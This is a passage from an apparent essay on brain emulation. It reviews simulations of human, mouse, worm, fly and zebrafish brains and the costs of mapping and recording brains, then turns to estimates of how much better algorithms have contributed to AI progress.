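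*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its method could build a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. For estimates of this kind, the team had a few processors build their share of a much larger network and measured the memory and time this took, without simulating any activity. Their largest actual run used 1,024 GPUs of another machine, Leonardo, for about 230 million neurons with random connections. News reports have nonetheless described a third human-scale run, on JUPITER. Futurism's *Computer Brain*, for example, reported in January 2026 that the team had shown a spiking network of that size could run there.

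Markus Diesmann, one of the team, argues for building such networks because large ones "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". If he is right, researchers cannot learn everything from scaled-down models. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex objected in the same article that "we can't actually build brains". Both can be right, since a network of the right size can reveal effects of scale even if its wiring doesn't match that of any real brain.

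### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The most detailed of the large runs covers a much smaller brain. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the cell properties and wiring came from the institute's databases of cell types and connections. Those databases combine data from many animals, so the model represents a typical mouse cortex rather than a particular one.

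Each neuron in the model has hundreds of compartments, compared with the single point used in the human-sized networks. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that very detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, often run thousands of times slower than real time. He said the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators (the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons) and detailed sensory input, and that adding them would require much more data than anyone has. He also warned that getting a simulation to run does not show that it is complete or correct.

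At this level of detail, hardware would still be a serious limit for larger animals. Arkhipov thinks a macaque's 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but if each neuron took as long to compute as in the mouse, one second of the macaque's brain activity would take about six hours to simulate. Hardware could become the main obstacle once good data are available.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Source of the wiring |
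|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | One person's brain scans, then random draws |
| CerebroSim human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Brain scans, then random draws |
| Jülich human-cortex scale | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER (an estimate) | Random connections |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | Databases of mouse cells and connections |

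### A worm with 302 neurons

Since 1986, biologists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. They assembled it from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so even a perfect model of the 1986 diagram would not emulate any one animal. About ten newer maps each come from a single worm.

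The diagram also leaves out how the cells behave. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes. Many others, including most motor neurons, pass on smoothly varying voltages, so the usual short rule for a spiking neuron doesn't fit them. To measure a cell's electrical properties directly, researchers have to cut open an immobilised worm and record from one or a few cells. They can instead use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. In one large set of recordings, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two frames per second, and followed about 150 neurons in the head, half of the nervous system.

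The worm's genes also encode over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between cells without a synapse, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because of this signalling outside the synapses. Yet no worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

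The oxytocin problem recurs here in a whole nervous system. Encouragingly, Randi and colleagues found the gap by stimulating everything in turn, without knowing what any circuit was for. Systematic measurement can therefore achieve some of what Byrnes thinks requires understanding, at least in an animal small enough to measure almost completely.

OpenWorm, a project open to volunteers that began in 2011, was the first broad attempt to combine what was known about the worm C. elegans into a simulation. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project's developers inferred the rest from related channels in other species. The simulated neurons can make a simulated body crawl, but they receive no sensory feedback from it.

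BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates a worm's brain and body in a closed loop. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each with many small compartments, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others by grouping cells with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings. The body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid, and its senses feed back into the neurons. When placed near an attractive chemical, the model worm zigzags towards it as a real one does.

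Zhao and colleagues calculated how closely the activity of each pair of simulated neurons rises and falls together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compared the results with real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 on that scale. Since the team tuned the synapses to reproduce such recordings, this mostly shows that the model can fit them. When the team removed the synapses and gap junctions, or the neurons' branches, the overall activity broke down and the simulated worm moved forward poorly. This is better evidence for the model because it shows that the simulated wiring contributes to the behaviour. Still, the model reproduces only one behaviour of an animal that also learns, sleeps, searches for food and avoids temperatures it associates with harm.

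Simeon and colleagues (2024) set the biology aside, pooling recordings from 284 worms and training ordinary artificial networks to predict each moment of activity from the previous ones. The predictions held up for roughly 20 time steps. Based on how errors shrank as data was added, extending this to 180 steps would take around 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations in the strict sense, so even if they succeeded, researchers would learn little from them about the worm's inner workings. But the group faced the same shortage of data, with more than enough computing power and too few recorded worms.

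### Fruit flies

The fruit fly's brain is much larger, with about 140,000 neurons, and in some ways has been modelled better. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the complete wiring diagram of an adult female's brain to model over 127,000 of its neurons with one simple rule. Each neuron added up its inputs according to the number and strength of its connections, and whether they excited or inhibited it. They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the signals spread.

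Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the right circuits responded, that firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced one feeding behavior and one grooming behavior. This is probably the best evidence so far that a brain can be copied without being understood. The model's builders did not specify what its feeding circuit was for, and they used about the simplest kind of model neuron, so a good deal of the function came from the wiring alone.

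However, feeding and grooming are quick responses to a clear stimulus, the kind of behaviour that depends most on fixed wiring and least on hormones, learning and mood. Most of the virtual brain was also silent, so it could not interfere with the feeding response. A living fly's brain is always active, and the same taste of sugar affects a hungry fly differently from a full one. The model did not fly, sing, learn or socialise.

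Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of cell in the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. The connectome specified which cells connected but not how each cell or synapse behaved, so they treated those properties as unknowns and trained the network to detect motion in video, using the methods engineers use for artificial networks. Although they never fitted the network to recordings of neurons, its predictions for individual cell types agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

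The result is remarkable, but it supports a weaker claim than Shiu's does. Wiring plus a correct guess about the circuit's purpose was enough to reproduce much of the cells' behavior. That guess is functional understanding, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary. It was easy to make because biologists had studied motion vision in flies for decades, but nobody could specify the task for most of a human brain.

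A brain model also needs a body before anyone can check its behaviour, and results from the combination are easy to overrate. NeuroMechFly, a detailed mechanical model of a fly, can walk, groom and fly by sight. In 2025 Schons noted that these movements came from a mixture of control methods inspired by biology, and that connecting the body to simulated neurons was still a plan. A connectome model joined to such a body may produce a very lifelike fly even if the brain only signals "walk" or "turn" and an engineered controller moves the six legs. The fly's gait would then be evidence about the controller. In a real fly the nerve cord controls the legs, and researchers have now mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, so a model could in principle include both. A simple check is to scramble the connections in the brain model and leave the body unchanged. If the fly still walks and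 grooms convincingly, the connectome was contributing little to those movements.

### Forecasting the activity of a zebrafish

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can record activity in most of the brain with a microscope. The best recordings cover about 80% of it, compared with half of the worm's neurons. Such recordings made possible the first standard test of how well a model predicts activity throughout a vertebrate's brain.

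In the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or ZAPBench, a program receives past activity from more than 70,000 neurons of a fish performing various tasks and must forecast what they do next. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) tried methods that treat each neuron's activity as a series of numbers, and others that treat the whole recording as a three-dimensional video. Neither type of method is an emulation. The benchmark will matter more once researchers finish reconstructing the fish's wiring, or connectome, because they can then compare forecasts made with and without it and measure how much it adds.

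A good forecasting score would not show that a model works like the fish's brain. Calcium imaging is usually too slow to show individual spikes, so two models with different millisecond-scale dynamics could forecast equally well. A model can also predict a fish's usual activity well but fail when an experimenter silences some of the fish's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want future tests to include embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances. In 2024, Liu and colleagues built simZFish, which addresses embodied behaviour for one reaction by joining a simple network to a virtual eye and body. The team also put it into a swimming robot.

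### The criteria for a minimal brain emulation

People disagree about what counts as progress partly because "emulation" covers everything from a random network of the right size to an exact copy. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a threshold they call a minimal brain emulation, the least a model must include before it counts as an emulation at all. Passing it would not show that the model is accurate. They also count a model as covering the whole brain only if it has at least 90% of the neurons. Schons puts the requirements into a plain list, as a lower bar for genuinely replicating a brain:

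- a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons
- diverse types of cell, including some that are not neurons
- full plasticity, with connections that grow and disappear
- neurons with several compartments
- several systems of neuromodulators that interact, with feedback
- time steps of a millisecond or less
- a virtual body.

The table applies the criteria that best separate the existing models.

| Model | Verified wiring | 90% of neurons | Compartments | Full plasticity | Neuromodulators | Body |
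|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan human brain | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| CerebroSim human brain | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| BAAIWorm | partly | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The two human models are marked "yes" for neurons only because they have the right number of them. None of the five models includes working glial cells. The fly vision model covers only part of a brain, and simZFish covers only the circuits for one reaction, so neither meets the basic requirement of simulating a whole brain.

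More hardware would help with compartments, since a human-sized network of detailed neurons is still out of reach. It would not help with the two empty columns, plasticity and neuromodulators, which are empty even for the worm, whose simulation needs no special hardware. Every "no" for the worm in the table is due to missing data or unfinished work.

The threshold may be too strict. If Shiu's fly model can predict feeding with point neurons, compartments may be unnecessary, and a list drawn up in advance may include other details that turn out not to matter. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves say it is unresolved which details an emulation needs. But plasticity is hard to drop from the list, since a model without it cannot learn.

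### Few people and little money

Critics often point out that the worm's wiring has been known since 1986, yet there is still no convincing digital worm. People in the field reply that hardly anyone has tried to build one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 including related work. No institute is devoted to emulating the worm. Many laboratories study the animal, but they collect data for their own questions, in different formats, and none has all the skills needed to emulate it.

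The forty-year figure is also misleading, because experimenters could not switch on worm neurons with light until 2005 or film most of the worm's brain at once until the 2010s. The worm is also hard to study despite its small size. Schons notes that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. A serious attempt has therefore been possible for perhaps ten or fifteen years, and nobody has yet funded one.

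The Human Brain Project had about a billion euros, but it spent most of the money on tools and on modelling mammalian brains, at a time when nobody had a complete connectome of anything larger than a worm. It shows that spending money on large simulations before the data exist does not produce an emulation. It does not show what the same sum would have achieved if spent on measuring a worm or a fly.

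The reply works against people who conclude from the lack of a worm emulation that emulation is infeasible, but it doesn't support the claim that hardware is the bottleneck. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, enough for six worms. Computing power is the only resource worm modellers have always had plenty of, and it became vastly cheaper while they waited for the others. If hardware had been the main obstacle, a few dozen enthusiasts with ordinary computers should have been able to emulate the worm.

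Neglect could also hide a harder problem. A well-funded team might measure every neuron in the worm and still find that the model drifts away from the animal, because of some slow process nobody thought to record. The only way to find out is to try, and Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure how every one of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs by systematically disturbing the neurons, probably over thousands of hours of experiments. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly within three to eight years. If this work is funded and still doesn't produce those emulations, slow progress will be much stronger evidence of difficulty than it is now.

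## What it costs to scan and record a brain

An emulation needs data on both the structure and the activity of a brain. Researchers slice and image a dead brain to find which neurons connect to which, and ideally which molecules are at each junction. They also need to know what the neurons do from moment to moment, which they can record only in a living brain. A modeller uses the structure to decide which equations to link together, and the activity to set the values in those equations and test the model. The best datasets contain both for the same animal, whose activity was recorded before its brain was sliced. One such project, on a larval zebrafish, has cost more than $10 million since 2019, according to Schons.

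### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and an ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250. Most maps therefore come from electron microscopes. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then stain it with heavy metals such as osmium to make the membranes visible. They cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Software aligns the images into a stack and traces each cell from one image to the next. Human proofreaders then correct the places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons.

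Even rare tracing mistakes matter, because a millimetre of axon can cross 50,000 images. If the software loses track of an axon once in every 100,000 images, it will trace about 39% of millimetre-long axons incorrectly.

A lack of computing power once held this work back. In 1971, the biologist Gerry Rubin arrived at the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the worm. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons, but realised after about two years that it was far too weak and switched to photographic prints and coloured markers.

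Electron microscopy shows shapes in grey but reveals little about chemistry, including which neurotransmitter a cell releases, which receptors a synapse has, and where the ion channels are. It also tends to miss gap junctions, which are only about two nanometres wide.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail. Technicians soak a slice of tissue in chemicals that form a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. They loosen the proteins so that the tissue can stretch, then add water to swell the gel. If it swells sixteenfold in every direction, a blur of 250 nanometres corresponds to only about 16 nanometres in the original tissue. Antibodies carrying dyes can also mark chosen proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN, a 2025 version whose developers traced neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as electron microscopists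 do and marked proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses.

This method detects only the proteins that researchers choose to stain, and laboratories have managed about 20 in one sample. Large pieces of tissue may swell unevenly, and the LICONN sample was only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

The nonprofit E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for 18 harmless marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random subset of them, which serves as its barcode. There are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible barcodes, which E11 Bio (2025) estimates is over 750 times the variety of earlier colour-labelling methods. If a section is damaged, software can use the barcodes to match the neuron fragments on either side. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

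A mouse has 70 million neurons, so about 270 would share each barcode on average, though most would be far apart and easy to distinguish. Getting the genes into the neurons is harder, because one of the better viruses that can travel through the blood reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. The neurons must also make the proteins while alive, so barcodes cannot help scan the brain of someone who died without the treatment.

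### How fast the price is falling

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 to reconstruct, in 2025 money. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. That works out to a halving roughly every five years, but the comparison mixes species, and mammalian neurons are much harder to reconstruct. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

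A complete map would cost around a billion dollars if the price per neuron fell to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Getting from $100 to one cent would take more than 13 halvings, or about 70 years at the historical pace.

The newest large map covers the male fly's brain and nerve cord, and is joint work by Janelia Research Campus, Google and others (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, 2026). It contains 166,700 neurons (WebWire, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*) and took about four years (The New Indian Express, *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*). A generative AI model smoothed over the gaps between blocks of tissue, and another traced the neurons, but people still checked the results.

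Schons had expected a complete zebrafish map in 2026. In September researchers were still building one, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language news article. Some of the new money is paying for wider access to the tools. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, wants to apply the technology across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

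In mice, the largest volume mapped at this resolution is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons. Two American projects each aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The Harvard-led project seems to be continuing without federal support after the National Institutes of Health changed its funding priorities in 2025.

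### The bill for a mouse

In 2023 the research foundation Wellcome published *Scaling up connectomics*, which estimates what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. The most expensive step in its estimate is manual proofreading, at about 100,000 person-years. Schons puts the total duration at up to 17 years. The costs below come from Schons and from Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024). The last column shows the effect of making proofreading 84 times as fast while nothing else changes.

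| Stage | 2023 estimate | With proofreading 84 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Aligning images and tracing cells by computer | $800 million | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.4 billion |

The factor of 84 comes from PATHFINDER, a system that Google Research introduced in 2025. It generates many ways of joining fragments of neurons, and a separate model, trained on neurons that people had checked, evaluates which combinations look like real cells. Google measured the gain on unusually high-quality images, so the gain may be smaller on other datasets.

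Another way to check the saving is to use PATHFINDER's proofreading speed, which Schons reports as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. Dividing Wellcome's figure by 84 gives only 1,200 person-years. Even at 3,700 person-years, proofreading would no longer make up most of the cost.

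Cutting the cost much further requires cheaper imaging and tracing. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, expects expansion microscopy to match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, and barcodes to remove most of the proofreading. He predicted in 2024 that the total cost could fall a hundredfold within five years. Schons describes a way to map a mouse brain for about $100 million, though later in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. These forecasts assume that several methods will work together on a whole brain, but each has so far worked only on small samples or at a coarser resolution. Payne says that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would also cost over $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they arrive.

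### Scaling up to a human

One of the fastest electron microscopes splits its beam into 91 and, allowing for downtime, captures up to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. A mouse brain contains 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels ten nanometres across, so the imaging takes

5 × 10<sup>17</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>8</sup> per second) = 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds ≈ 80 years

on one microscope, or four years on twenty. A human brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 2,400 times as large. It would therefore take 80 × 2,400, or about 190,000 microscope-years.

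Scanning a human brain in five years would take about 38,000 microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, they would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion, and maintenance would cost about as much again. Even these figures assume that every microscope runs at its best sustained speed. Elsewhere, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using 40 to 50 microscopes for five years to scan a mouse brain, which would raise the human figure from about 190,000 microscope-years to about half a million.

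Expansion microscopy could be much slower or much faster, depending on the microscope. The LICONN team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope, and at that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, captures voxels 56 times as fast and costs $175,000–250,000. If it could work at that speed on tissue prepared for LICONN, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. A five-year scan would then need about 3,200 microscopes, which would cost less than a billion dollars in total. But ExA-SPIM's resolution is currently far too coarse to trace every neuron. Each extra round of staining would also require imaging the whole brain again.

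*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) describes a mouse map as possibly achievable soon and a human one as a more distant goal. But the human scan looks like a problem of scale. Fixed tissue does not move or heal, so a project can divide it among thousands of machines and take as long as necessary.

### Recording a living brain

Money helps much less with recording neural activity. To compare recordings, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of useful measurements per second, capped at 200 per neuron. By this measure, recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008.

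Even so, every method involves a tradeoff. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time. Calcium imaging has recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but only twice a second. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, and can detect spikes in tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons. But the signal is faint, and the bright light it requires damages cells, so most sessions last only minutes. Chemical signals are even harder to record. Researchers have sensors for perhaps 15 of the brain's slower signalling chemicals, while a mouse brain contains at least 500 peptides, roughly half of them classical signalling molecules.

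Measuring a million neurons twice a second produces two million measurements per second. Schons calculates that recording a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion per second, which is 7,000 times as many, and a human brain 17 trillion. If recording rates kept improving a hundredfold every 17 years, they would reach the level needed for a whole mouse brain in about 33 years.

Existing methods are unlikely to keep up that pace because of physical limits. Brain tissue scatters light, and even the deepest-reaching microscopes cannot make out single cells more than about 1.3 millimetres down, while a mouse's brain is several millimetres deep. Devices inside the brain avoid this problem but take up space and give off heat. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, assumed that a recorder should displace no more than 1% of a brain's volume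 and warm it by no more than 2 °C. For a mouse, those limits allow about 4.2 cubic millimetres of equipment and 40 milliwatts of heat.

Dividing this among 75 million neurons leaves each neuron half a billionth of a watt and a cube less than four micrometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues mention "neural dust", implants powered and read by ultrasound, as a speculative way to record a whole mouse brain. But these implants measure 50 to 100 micrometres. Only about 34,000 cubes of 50 micrometres would fit within the 1% allowance, so each would have to record more than 2,000 neurons.

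Marblestone and colleagues called their limits first approximations and thought the brain could probably tolerate more heat than they had allowed. They concluded that every existing method needed to improve by orders of magnitude, and suggested new ones, such as light detectors placed inside the brain. Their calculations show that buying more of today's equipment won't be enough to record a whole mammalian brain, but they don't prove that doing so is impossible.

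Human brains are larger and also harder to access. Optical recording requires genetic changes to the neurons, which researchers cannot currently make in people. During brain surgery, researchers have used electrodes to record about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. A project to emulate a particular person would have a detailed scan but almost no recordings from single neurons.

### Is data really the bottleneck?

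*Press & Media*, MxSchons GmbH's introduction to the 2025 report for journalists, summarises the field: "Data is the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms." The models of worms and flies support this claim.

The line is too simple for mammals, since memory and the links between chips also limit simulations at that scale. The claim about algorithms holds only for programs that simulate brains. But better algorithms for reading images have made brain maps far cheaper, and PATHFINDER's gain in proofreading also came from software.

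Brain data can be missing for several reasons. Wiring diagrams are missing mostly because there are too few microscopes and technicians and too little money. A recording may be missing because nobody has invented an instrument that can make it. Other data are missing because researchers do not know which molecules to measure.

If "hardware" in the original argument means only computers, the small models count against it. If the word also covers instruments, much of the argument still holds for the wiring diagram. A laboratory can trace a neuron without knowing what it does, and once the methods work, adding machines increases how much can be mapped.

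But the wider claim is less useful for forecasting. Muehlhauser and Salamon's hope of a predictable date fits computer chips, which have improved steadily for decades. Brain mapping has a few projects on different species, sudden jumps such as PATHFINDER, and funding that can disappear when government priorities change. Recording also needs new inventions, and extending a price trend can't predict when they will arrive.

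### From structure to function

Since nobody can record every neuron in a mammal, Zanichelli and colleagues want to infer what the cells do from what a scan shows. Let *s* stand for everything the scan reveals about a synapse, such as its size, its receptors and the types of cell it joins. Let *θ* stand for the numbers a model needs, such as the strength and duration of the synapse's response. The task is to find a rule *q* such that

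*θ* = *q*(*s*).

With a reliable *q*, a project could scan a dead brain and calculate the settings for its model. But *s* may leave out something important. Two synapses can look the same in an electron microscope but have different receptors. The neurotransmitter glutamate is enough to activate AMPA receptors, while NMDA receptors pass much current only if the receiving cell's voltage is already raised. An image of the synapse's shape therefore does not show which response to model. More imaging of the same kind would not fix this, but a stain for the right receptor might.

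Zanichelli and colleagues propose a direct test in which experimenters record from neurons in a living animal, then use expansion microscopy to measure the receptors in those same cells. By comparing the two, they could look for the smallest set of molecular markers that predicts how a synapse behaves. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex could also help researchers learn part of the rule for predicting synapse behaviour, because they recorded about 75,000 of its neurons before slicing it. But those calcium recordings miss many individual spikes, and a rule learned in visual cortex may fail in the brainstem.

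Finding *q* might not take much insight. If 20 markers are enough, researchers could collect many examples and train a neural network to make the predictions, without anyone understanding why the circuits produce thought. The 2008 argument allowed for this kind of detail knowledge. But Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of markers. Many different settings can also fit passive recordings equally well, so experimenters would have to stimulate and silence cells to find the right ones.

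Researchers would need more insight if a synapse's behaviour depended on something outside *s*, such as a hormone or the cell's recent history. A network trained on incomplete data might predict ordinary activity well but fail under stress or during sleep. As with oxytocin, someone would first have to suspect what was missing.

Relying on *q* also affects whose brain the emulation would copy. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because their data will come from many individuals. To emulate a particular person, the wiring would come from that person's scan, but the rule for interpreting it would come from other brains. The emulation would miss any differences between that person's synapses and the rule unless the scan happened to show them.

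## Measurements of how much better methods have contributed to AI

The other half of the argument is that AGI needs new ideas as well as bigger computers. One way to check this is to look at AI's history. If ideas matter, a computer running today's methods should achieve more than the same computer running the methods of ten years ago, and researchers have tried to measure how much more.

### Counting the computing power saved

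The usual approach is to fix a level of performance and track how much computing power it takes to reach it. If a score took 900 units of computing power last year and takes 300 this year, methods have become three times as efficient. Researchers call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain:

*f* = computing power the old method needs ÷ computing power the new method needs.

This gain is the efficiency factor in effective compute, so a company that uses four times as much computing power as last year, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the share of the growth that comes from better methods is

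log 3 / log 12 ≈ 44%.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by efficiency, has therefore grown about 10- to 30-fold a year. Better methods supply between 30% and 53% of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the hardware part into better chips and more spending on chips, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is the bottom of the range implied by the safety report's figures.

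Much of the hardware growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. When compute grows more slowly, methods account for a larger share of the combined growth even if they improve no faster. If efficiency rises a steady threefold a year, methods supply 41% of that growth when training compute grows fivefold a year, and 53% when it grows 2.6-fold.

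### From chess to language models

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter uses an early example from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Six years later, a program called Deep Junior played at a similar level with about a hundredth of the computing power, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.2-fold a year. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered a wider range of problems, including board games, logic puzzles, factoring and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined gain.

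*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a direct comparison by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran logic-solving programs from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. But in a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, fewer than half had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many had not improved at all.

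Ho and colleagues then measured progress in language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. The error of such a model depends mainly on its number of adjustable parameters, *N*, and on the amount of text it learned from, *D*. The team fitted the formula

error = *A*/*N*<sub>eff</sub><sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sub>eff</sub><sup>β</sup>,

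where *N*<sub>eff</sub> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> are the real quantities multiplied by a factor that grows steadily from year to year. This factor stands for better methods. Training a model takes about 6*ND* operations, so the two growth rates add up. If methods doubled the value of each parameter every 24 months and of each word every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8.

By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it would have fallen about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical computing power grew about a million-fold over the same period, so better methods supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

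When the team instead measured how much each factor had reduced the models' errors, it attributed only 5–40% of the reduction to better methods. Between a simple network of 2012 and GPT-3, for example, the share was about 19%. The results are also less direct than the precise halving time suggests. No pair of models in the data showed a saving of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Developers had adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text.

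### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale to allow comparisons over longer periods. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, drew a line through the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computing power so far. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a statistical model and got a lower figure. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, collects these results and adds his own best guess in a 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

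| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with later data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main approach | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's essay, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

If methods improved tenfold a year while training compute grew fivefold, methods would supply 59% of the combined growth. The range in Ho's essay gives shares from 30% to 71%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists older estimates of 5–40%, 35% and about 50%, all from people at Epoch AI.

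The ranges are wide partly because few models have both a known amount of training compute and a comparable score, so a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computing power. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold a year. The 2024 study also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is false, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower as a result. A study of 809 models, described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), tries to fix this by separating methods the whole field shares from advantages held by single companies.

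Scher's figure is for matching a capability that other models already have, which can be much easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, called the teacher, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

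### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

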